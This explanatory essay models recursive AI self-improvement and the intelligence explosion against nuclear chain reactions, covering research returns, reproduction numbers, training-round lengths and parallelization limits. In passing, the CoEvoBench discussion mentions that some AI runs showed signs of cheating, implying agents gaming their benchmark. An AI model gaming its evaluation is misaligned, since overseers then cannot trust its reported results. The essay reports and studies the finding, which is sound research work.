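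Cunningham and colleagues replace the single exponent with a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along this loop to get its strength, then add the direct effect of existing technology on further progress (1 − β in Jones's equation). The total must exceed one for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that growth keeps speeding up even if human labour and hardware stay constant.

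This version also covers partial automation. If people still do enough of the work that a 1 percent rise in A adds only half a percent to research effort, the exponent becomes 1 + λ/2 − β, and r must exceed 2.

### Where r differs from k

Both r and k have a threshold at 1, but crossing it has different effects. A pile without an outside source goes from decay to exponential growth when k passes 1. In the research model, growth slows over time if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. It is exponential only when r equals 1.

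The difference arises because discoveries last, while each generation of neutrons disappears within moments, so a neutron population that fails to replace itself shrinks. Even if a discovery led to nothing further, A would stay where it was, and the AI researchers already running would go on finding things. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.8, A eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power of 6.7, with no ceiling. Eth and Davidson call this case a "fizzle", but it is very different from the fizzle in Yudkowsky's paper, where the returns from reinvestment stop growing almost at once. In one of their illustrations, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to the overall pace of frontier AI when they wrote.

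A commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's analogy raised a different objection. Two quantities matter in a pile: the amount of fissile material, which determines k, and the number of neutrons, which multiplies. Doubling the neutrons makes the pile twice as active but no more likely to sustain itself. In the simplest models of self-improvement, a single quantity, intelligence, both grows and drives the growth. The commenter proposed fire as a better comparison, because a fire's heat keeps it going.

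The objection is right about the pile, but fire is also an imperfect analogy. Whether wood catches fire depends on how hot it already is, so adding heat can ignite it. But in the power-law model, r is the same at every level of A. If r is 0.8, no amount of progress will raise it to one, and if r is 1.2, growth accelerates as soon as AI does all the research.

Adding uranium to a pile raises k, but adding chips in this model raises C, which multiplies the pace of research and leaves r unchanged. With λ = 0.6, twice the hardware shortens every doubling time by about a third. The model therefore has no "critical mass" of computing power, although more hardware could strengthen the feedback in models where a shortage of chips had been limiting it. Handing more of the research to AI comes closer to adding uranium, since it raises the exponent.

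### Exponential growth and a k of one

The two meanings of k are easy to confuse when the term is used metaphorically. Yudkowsky uses it this way to describe the gradual scenario he calls the intelligence combustion, a view he attributes to Hanson. According to this argument, world economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, neither slowing well below that nor accelerating well above it, which implies a metaphorical k slightly above one.

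This does not follow for neutrons, because a k of one means no growth, and any constant k above one means exponential growth, whether it is 1.0006 in Fermi's pile or about 2.3 in a bomb. Exponential growth therefore shows that k is above one, but working out how far above also requires knowing how long each round takes. For the same growth rate per unit of time, longer rounds mean a larger k.

The inference makes more sense if the meaning of k has shifted, without acknowledgment, to something like r, since growth on fixed inputs is exactly exponential when r = 1. But the world economy has not grown on fixed inputs. When research effort rises at a steady rate, Jones's equation gives exponential growth at any r, because technology grows r times as fast as the effort. The growth record would look just as exponential at r = 0.3 as at r = 3. The two cases differ in how much extra effort the growth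 took, which Bloom and colleagues measured.

### Ten doublings on either side of the threshold

To see how much it matters whether r is just above or just below 1, suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of A takes four months. In the power-law model, each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| r | β | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
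|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 10.2 months | 67 months | 256 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 months | 19 months | 21 months |

Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold improvement. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

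The time these ten doublings take does not jump at r = 1. They take 40.8 months at r = 0.99 and 39.3 months at r = 1.01, a difference of about six weeks. Moving from r = 1.2 to r = 2 crosses no threshold but saves eleven months. A pile, by contrast, levels off when k is just below 1 and keeps doubling when k is just above it.

The threshold at r = 1 matters more over a larger number of doublings. Twenty doublings take over 21 years at r = 0.8 and under four years at r = 1.2. At r = 2, the second ten doublings take only about two months, and the model reaches infinity soon afterwards. Anyone who uses the table to argue for a sharp break at r = 1 has to assume that λ and β stay the same even after a million-fold improvement.

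The returns to research also do not determine the timetable alone, because the change in doubling time from one doubling to the next depends on β − λ. With λ = 0.2 and r = 2, ten doublings take 30 months, the same as with λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2. Eth and Davidson in effect assume λ = 1. Starting from a doubling time of one month, they find that at r = 3 the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, each 63 percent as long as the last. With λ = 0.6, each would be 76 percent as long as the last.

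### Burtsev's reproduction number

A closer counterpart of k appears in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks what happens to a small extra improvement in AI, over and above the progress already under way. Does it lead to further improvements that make up for the added difficulty of going on, or does its effect die away? The answer depends on three quantities:

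- **Recursive gain (a)** is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **Operational closure (χ)** is the share of that gain that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment to reach the next system. It differs from autonomy. People can take part in a process with high closure, while a fully automated one has low closure if most of its results fail their tests.
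- **Hardening (h)** is how quickly research becomes less productive as AI advances.

The reproduction number is R = χa/h. Suppose a small improvement would raise research productivity by 3 percent, but only half of that gain is realized, and added difficulty lowers productivity by 2 percent. Then R is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive rounds of development. The effect grows when R is above one.

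Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, as the average fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. If that scale is the logarithm of A, the Jones-type model is a special case of his. The gain that gets through is λ, the hardening is β, and R equals r when the loop has no delay. The two models therefore share a threshold, but in Burtsev's model the gain and the hardening can vary as AI advances.

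His framing also shows that one laboratory's percentage lead over another behaves like a neutron population. If two laboratories follow the same path in the worked example and one has 1 percent more A, its lead shrinks to about 0.35 percent over ten doublings at r = 0.8 and grows to about 2 percent at r = 1.2. So r separates decay from growth, as k does, but in the percentage lead rather than in A itself. The lead in time stays the same in both cases, because the second laboratory follows the first after a fixed interval.

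Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a supercritical process, one with R above 1. Lavish funding, abundant hardware or many human researchers can produce fast progress even with R below 1, because they speed up the feedback and the hardening equally. A process that has just passed R = 1 amplifies improvements so slowly at first that it may look like ordinary progress. The length of each development round also limits how fast improvements are amplified.

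### Four scenarios and a finite runway

To illustrate the model, Burtsev puts today's AI at 0 on a capability scale and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence across a specified set of tasks) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI, substantially better performance on the same tasks) at 0.8. Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1. Hardening increases without limit as capability approaches 1. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula, and the times are the ones he reports.

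| Scenario | Recursive gain (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says that no direct measurements yet constrain the recursive gain, the hardening or the rise in closure, and that he chose values to show different kinds of behaviour, so the years are not forecasts. He set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with two surveys of experts, the older from 2023. He also chose the positions of AGI and ASI, and the dates depend heavily on them. With ASI at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the no-feedback case would reach it in 56 years instead of 96.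 The comparisons between the rows are more useful than the dates, though they too depend on the shape he gave the hardening.

In the smooth-scaling scenario, R never gets above about 0.18, yet the feedback brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and ASI by about 22. The effects of any single improvement fade, but the effects of a long series of improvements add up. A subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons from its source similarly. Showing that R is well below one would therefore rule out self-amplification, but not a large effect on the timetable.

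In the weak-supercritical scenario, R starts at 0.75, passes one when AI has covered about 11 percent of the scale, and drops back below one at about 30 percent, well before AGI. R stays above one for about five years, but Burtsev's equations imply that the pace of progress rises by less than 2 percent in that time, so someone watching only the pace would probably notice nothing. Without feedback, the pace would have fallen by more than a third over the same part of the scale. The whole stretch from AGI to ASI is subcritical, yet it takes 11.8 years instead of 72 because the accumulated gains in research productivity remain after amplification has stopped.

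In this version of the model, a paradigm can take AI only so far. As AI nears that limit, hardening grows without bound while the gain does not, so R must eventually fall below one and the supercritical spell ends without anyone intervening. This happens even in the rapid scenario, though only after AI has passed both AGI and ASI. Like an exploding bomb core, the process changes the conditions that sustained it, but the core flies apart for good, whereas research can find a new paradigm. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that moves the limit further away raises R at once, and progress could pass through several supercritical spells with slower periods between them.

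## How long each round of improvement takes

Chicago Pile-1 took 1,155 generations to double its activity, and it did so in roughly a minute only because each generation was so short. If each had lasted half a year, the doubling would have taken nearly 580 years.

A threshold looks sudden only when many rounds fit into the time people care about. If one process shrinks by 10 percent each round and another grows by 10 percent, they differ by a factor of about seven after ten rounds. After 200 rounds, the first has shrunk to almost nothing, while the second has grown about 190 million-fold. Those 200 rounds take a century at two rounds a year, but about six weeks at one round every five hours.

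### Continuous growth and growth in rounds

In Jones's equation, as Ord and others apply it to AI, any improvement in A, the efficiency of AI software, instantly speeds up research, so there are no separate rounds of improvement. Ord argues that this simplification largely determines whether the models produce singular growth.

With fixed hardware, the equation is dA/dt = cA^p, where c is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β. When p is above one, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, such as 87 percent at p = 1.2. The doubling times therefore have a finite sum, which at p = 1.2 is about 7.7 times the first doubling time. Infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time, so all super-exponential growth in equations of this form leads to a singularity.

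Real feedback takes time, as in Ord's example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. Each increase in volume has to travel through the air before the microphone picks it up. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second long. A continuous equation describes steps that short well enough, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

Ord therefore also studies growth that moves in rounds, with each round adding an amount f(A) to the current A. Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. In rounds of one unit each, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, since the number of digits roughly doubles each round. But A is finite after every round, and only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A can't reach infinity in finite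 time, however steeply f rises. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Ord finds the same for a continuous equation with a fixed delay, so the waiting time prevents the singularity even when growth isn't in steps.

### Ord's theorem

To get singular growth from rounds, the rounds themselves must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, borrowing the term from chain reactions, epidemics and population growth. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

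- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, so that A grows without bound.

If the lengths of the rounds have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and carry A past every level. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A has a ceiling no matter how many rounds take place, so meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly missing the other.

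In an example from Ord, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, the first four rounds take about 2.1 units and bring A to a number with 620 digits. But A is still finite at every date, because the total time the rounds take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

In his passing example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The lengths add up to about 100.6 units and the gains have no finite total, so A reaches infinity at that time. But at time 100, A has risen by only about 516. This singular process grows slowly for more than 99 percent of its course, while the process that never becomes singular would pass any level of practical interest almost at once. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps little in predicting how fast it is over the range that anyone would live through.

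Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of computer hardware meets both conditions. In it, AI does the research needed to keep computer speeds doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. All the rounds together take four years, and computer speed in the model then becomes infinite.

By this arithmetic, the twentieth round would last about two minutes, and the AI would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time. Hans Moravec later found that the round lengths can have a finite sum even if speeds don't double each time. The sum is finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Ord considers it highly unlikely that any real generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero.

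### Burtsev's delay limit

A feedback loop can be worrying without producing a singularity, so it also matters how fast the loop can amplify improvements when the delay is fixed. Burtsev derives a limit in terms of his reproduction number R. If a small extra improvement takes a time τ to return as greater research productivity, its effect can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ. Roughly, the loop can multiply the improvement by R once per delay, and extra research effort doesn't shorten the delay.

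Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year in his main scenarios. With R = 1.2, the growth rate is at most ln(1.2)/0.5, or about 0.36 per year, so the extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. The neutron count in Fermi's pile, which was only 0.06 percent above critical, doubled about a million times as fast. The AI doubling time applies only to the extra improvement, and AI capability as a whole may be growing much faster.

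More research effort brings the loop closer to this limit, but with diminishing effect. If research moves fast enough for the added difficulty alone to cut its productivity by 63 percent a year, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of 5.5 years. Ten times the research throughput reduces that to 2.3 years, and a hundred times to 1.94. Halving the delay halves the limit itself, to about 11 months. A stronger loop also shortens the doubling time. At R = 5.3, the peak in Burtsev's rapid scenario, the extra improvement could double in two and a half months despite the half-year delay. Long rounds therefore rule out a very sudden takeoff near the threshold, but they limit its speed much less when each round multiplies the gain several times over.

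### The rounds in AI research

Ord describes feedback loops in AI research in which each round takes anywhere from seconds to decades. The shortest involve scaffolding, the code around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. An AI can rewrite this code in seconds, though testing the new version takes longer. Faster models and quicker tests would shorten each round, but Ord expects that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffolding would soon run out of improvements.

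Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CoEvoBench*. They gave leading AI models 24 hours and four graphics processors to improve a small agent by changing its scaffold, its trained weights or both. In successful runs, the first new version the AI tested typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain. The first gain was the largest in 25 of the 28 successful runs without signs of cheating. The longest run tested 16 versions, and after rapid early gains, only two later versions beat the best so far.

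The experiment shows how quickly a short loop can stop producing improvements, but the same model did the research throughout, whereas in recursive self-improvement the improved agent would take over the research. The budget was also small, at one day with four processors.

Xiao and colleagues' results also suggest that fast loops depend on slower ones. Weights trained to work with one scaffold often failed with another. When they moved the trained agents to a reference scaffold, the agents' average score fell from 19.8 to 2.6 percent, although the same scaffold improved the score of a standard version of the model. A quick change to the scaffold can therefore require another round of training.

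Post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training run, can also be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor's system collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison test, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13 percent.

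Versions of Composer are five hours apart, but the generation time of self-improvement may be much longer, because each version would also have to help produce a better successor. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent, though more informative, as agents take on longer tasks. Rounds could then lengthen as AI improves, because it takes longer to find out whether a long task went well.

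Pretraining is the main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's analysis, reports that pretraining a leading model usually took about three months in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At least for this loop, then, one long step has been getting longer, whereas singular growth would require the whole round to shrink towards zero.

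Epoch AI also expects the trend to end, because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. A developer with a fixed deadline can start training now or wait for better chips and methods. If these improve at a combined rate g, the useful work done by a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware improves 1.35-fold. These figures give a g of about 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, which the trend would reach around 2027. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month, so faster software progress could lead developers to shorten their training runs.

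This depends on developers choosing the length of their training runs roughly as they do in the model. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past runs mostly stayed within the model's upper limits, but that the data do not support the model's account of how researchers choose the length.

The time between product releases is a poor measure of how long a round takes. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026 and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with helping to speed up the schedule. But several releases can share one pretraining run, and a release does not show when the new model began to improve the research behind the next one.

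The hardware loops are slower still. AI can propose a better chip for existing factories, but the chip speeds up research only after design checks, manufacturing and installation in data centres. AI could shorten the design work much more easily than the physical steps. Ord estimates that the longest loop takes decades, because it involves developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips.

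These loops run at the same time, so the overall pace depends on whether the fast ones, scaffolding and post-training, could sustain acceleration alone. If they could, the months spent on pretraining would matter little, much as delayed neutrons stop setting the pace once a pile is prompt critical. If the fast loops run out of gains until a new model arrives, pretraining sets the pace. The results from Xiao and colleagues favour the second possibility, within the limits of their experiment.

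### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

A software intelligence explosion would need no new chips, so it would avoid the slowest feedback loops. Each generation might still require training a new model, but Forethought tentatively concludes that this would slow the acceleration, not stop it.

Its first argument starts from an estimate that, once AI has fully automated the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each round of improvement includes retraining, training must also become twice as fast for the pace to double. Researchers can achieve this by using one more doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a more capable one in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings in efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

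In the power-law model, retraining doesn't block the explosion because the exponent p always stays above one. If the pace doubles after every n doublings of software, p is 1 + 1/n. Retraining changes n to n + 1, which lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17 in the median case. In a very aggressive case where n is one, p falls from 2 to 1.5, a much bigger loss of acceleration. This result depends on developers being able to keep making training faster, partly by spreading the work over many chips at once. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

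Forethought's second analysis uses a simple spreadsheet model in which fully automated research begins while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months the model then takes to reach infinite capability. The rows also differ in how fast software improves at the start, so the effect of retraining is clearest when comparing figures within a row.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
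|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, compared with 20 percent longer in the first argument. The results differ because the first argument assumes that automation comes gradually and that developers shorten their training runs along the way. In the spreadsheet, full automation comes suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times faster than in early 2025 but training still takes as long as before. A sudden jump to full automation would therefore make the explosion that follows slower than a gradual transition would.

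In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training still takes about three months when it begins. It could be quicker if training runs had already shortened to a month or less, or if large gains came from improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and more efficient ways to run a model.

The infinity in the spreadsheet also depends on the absence of fixed rounds. Computing power accumulates continuously in a single training run, and the AI becomes more productive as the total rises. By Ord's theorem, any minimum time between generations would remove the infinity, though the acceleration would still occur until that minimum began to limit the pace.

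### From human speed to machine speed

If the length of a round does have a minimum, Ord thinks takeoff might go through several phases. He assumes that each round improves A by a constant factor:

- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and A grows at a roughly steady percentage rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Only this phase is super-exponential.
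- **Machine-speed exponential.** The research is fully automated and rounds are about as short as they can be. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Plateau.** A approaches a ceiling and growth slows to a stop. The ceiling might come from the limits of the current algorithms or hardware, well below the limits of intelligence itself.

Suppose that each round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later round takes 20 percent less time than the last. With no minimum length, A reaches infinity after 60 months. With a minimum of one month, the first twelve rounds are the same and take 56 months, by which time A has risen about 4,000-fold. A then doubles every month, reaching about 65,000 times its starting level at month 60. Only the first version reaches infinity in a finite time, but someone living through the first 56 months could not tell the two apart.

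Much of the case for a fast takeoff is therefore consistent with Ord's theorem. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that after AI automates the research, software could become a million to ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before reaching its limits. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. This is 20 to 53 doublings. At a constant exponential rate, those doublings would take about five months to a year if each took a week, and 20 to 53 years if each took a year.

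In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says it is a "big deal" whether the doubling time is a week or a decade, and that theory is often little help in answering this. He thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible.

A growth rate can also keep rising without growth reaching infinity at a finite date. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of AI grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, and 30 percent in the third, with the rate rising by 10 percentage points each month. The measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but stay finite at every date. Progress could be dangerous even without a rising growth rate. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about its course, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace.

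## Whether AI researchers are interchangeable units

Two neutrons with the same energy at the same point in a pile are equally likely to cause a fission. They also rarely compete for the same nucleus, because there are far more uranium nuclei than neutrons. Doubling the neutrons therefore doubles the fissions. Simple takeoff models treat research in nearly the same way. Jones's equation represents all research effort as one number, L, and Eth and Davidson convert any gain in an AI's ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. These models account for duplicated work only through the constant exponent λ.

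### A leading researcher and a crowd of students

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Suppose a first-year computer science student is a thousandth as productive as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model then implies that a thousand students could replace Radford, and that a few more would outperform him. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of students could do this in AI research. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

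A formula in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues extends the assumption to models of different ability. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. With the estimates they cite, each extra point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model should equal between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. That could be about right for routine work, but it is hard to believe for a problem that the older model can't solve at all. Cunningham and colleagues describe the underlying estimate as out of date.

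*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgement separately from coding. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics processor. The study scored models by how much computing time they needed compared with the best human expert on each task. The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. OpenAI's older o1 scored 0.07, meaning the experts needed an estimated 7 percent of its computing time to match its final result.

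Even with 14 times as long, o1 would not necessarily match the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that older models often struggled to improve much on their first solution and fell back on adjusting its settings. Quantity may substitute for quality when the gap is smaller. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its results were no longer statistically distinguishable from those of Opus 5.5, though it cost 42 percent more to run. But the improvement over its usual setting was also within the margin of error.

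*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that established, over more than 150 iterations, that one system could not escape a trade-off between coherence and genre purity. A human then designed a way around the trade-off that the paper argues the agent could never have proposed.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 of the AI models' final submissions, in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, or in the human experts' submissions. These results don't support the conclusion that people supply original ideas and AI supplies only volume. Tasks that allow 40 hours on one processor may not call for invention.

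### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks and tracks both capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Human labour and hardware stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so plenty of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

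Suppose each 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology, A, raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. A software intelligence explosion then requires both

λη > β

and

λμ > (1 − σ)β

If η is 1, the inequality for efficiency is the familiar condition that r exceeds one. It rules out a failure in which AI learns to do more tasks but the supply of AI labour stays the same, so each new task takes computing power from the others. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are what adds researchers.

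The inequality for capability rules out the opposite failure, in which AI becomes enormously productive at the tasks it can do but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The lower σ is, the more the remaining human tasks slow research down, and the faster their share has to shrink.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to an imaginary laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, using his baseline σ of 0.61. Each entry is the laboratory's total research capacity, measured in human researchers.

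| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | AI labour worth 90,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 64,000 | 367,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 134 million |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises capacity by 40 percent over the first column. With AI labour worth 9,000 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing, because the laboratory has a total of only 10,000 researchers' worth of labour. Large gains require increases in both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

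Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also separates the share of tasks that AI performs from its productivity at them in his model. (He is not the Jones of the growth equation.) If an AI model starts writing better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, but in Tadepalli's terms it has become more efficient, because it could already do the task.

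The Radford problem therefore comes back on a smaller scale. Choosing a research direction is one task among many, and within that task, many mediocre choices still count as equal to one excellent one. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. But AI with better judgement than any human counts only as an efficiency gain, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and it never reaches full automation.

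### Dividing the work among a million copies

Doubling the number of equally able researchers may not double their output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts goods with ideas. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but if two research teams make the same discovery, the second discovery is nearly worthless. A million AI researchers therefore help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different tasks, carry them out at the same time, and combine the results.

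Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

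The outcome after automation then depends on how fast this technology raises the ceiling on useful effort. Adding a ceiling to Jones's equation roughly illustrates Trammell's three cases. With r = 2 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, but steady growth requires only 1.4 times as many.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result survives. Each doubling of software takes 81 percent as long as the one before.
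- If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, but by more than 1.4 times per doubling, growth still accelerates, though less. At 1.7 times, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before.
- If the ceiling rises by only 1.4 times, every doubling takes equally long. Automation may have raised the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Evidence that r is above one would therefore not settle whether an explosion follows. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence leaves out a quantity that hardly anyone has measured.

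Some of the limit comes from steps that must happen in order. A bigger cluster can run more experiments at once, but an experiment can't build on the results of one that hasn't finished. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about their own measure. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas more processors only allow more experiments in each round.

The rest comes from coordination, and there is some direct evidence about it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. On long tasks, coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. Code output grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on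 tasks with a fixed target, which suggests that extra researchers are more useful when there are more directions to try.

These exponents resemble λ, but they measure lines of code rather than progress. They are also probably too low, because the headcount leaves out the chief executive. Zarov and colleagues calculate that if output were exactly proportional to the whole team's size, this omission would produce an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1.

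The main benefit of the team was speed. A single agent that produced as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's improvement in score, but the team reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Working together also took training. Two models without this training did worse as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while the trained model did better as a team on 12 of 16. Such training is an example of the parallelization technology that Trammell describes.

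Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and carried insights from one group to another. The proof shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one result, but nobody ran a single agent for comparison, so we can't tell how much the last thousand added.

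Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. The compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But InfoQ (2026) reports that when the agents worked on the kernel, several would run into the same bug, fix it separately and overwrite one another's work. The extra agents became useful again after Carlini divided the problem by having each one compile part of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, so that they would look for bugs in different places.

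### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents shared notes while rewriting a software library. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features from equivalent starting points, and the second versions did not improve the best score. Each agent could see from the notes what the others had finished, but not reliably what they were about to try.

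Shared mistakes may matter more than repeated work. Trammell remarks that a hundred copies of a model as smart as Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, the average judgement of a million copies is no more accurate than that of five independent judges. Neutrons don't have this problem, because a chain reaction doesn't depend on differences between them.

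More communication does not necessarily help. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel improved results on three of four tasks. The exception was the task closest to AI research, improving how a small language model is trained. Progress still levelled off when the agents could communicate. They did better when they periodically discarded their accumulated sessions and started over.

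*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares agents that explored independently, agents that shared their experience, and agents that shared it while playing specialised roles. The specialised agents produced the fastest code in all seven comparisons, by 1.9 to 27.5 percent over independent exploration and by 1.3 to 33.9 percent over sharing alone. These ranges imply that in at least one comparison, sharing alone produced code about 10 percent slower than independent work did. So copies gain from pooling what they know, but someone or something has to keep them from all using it in the same way.

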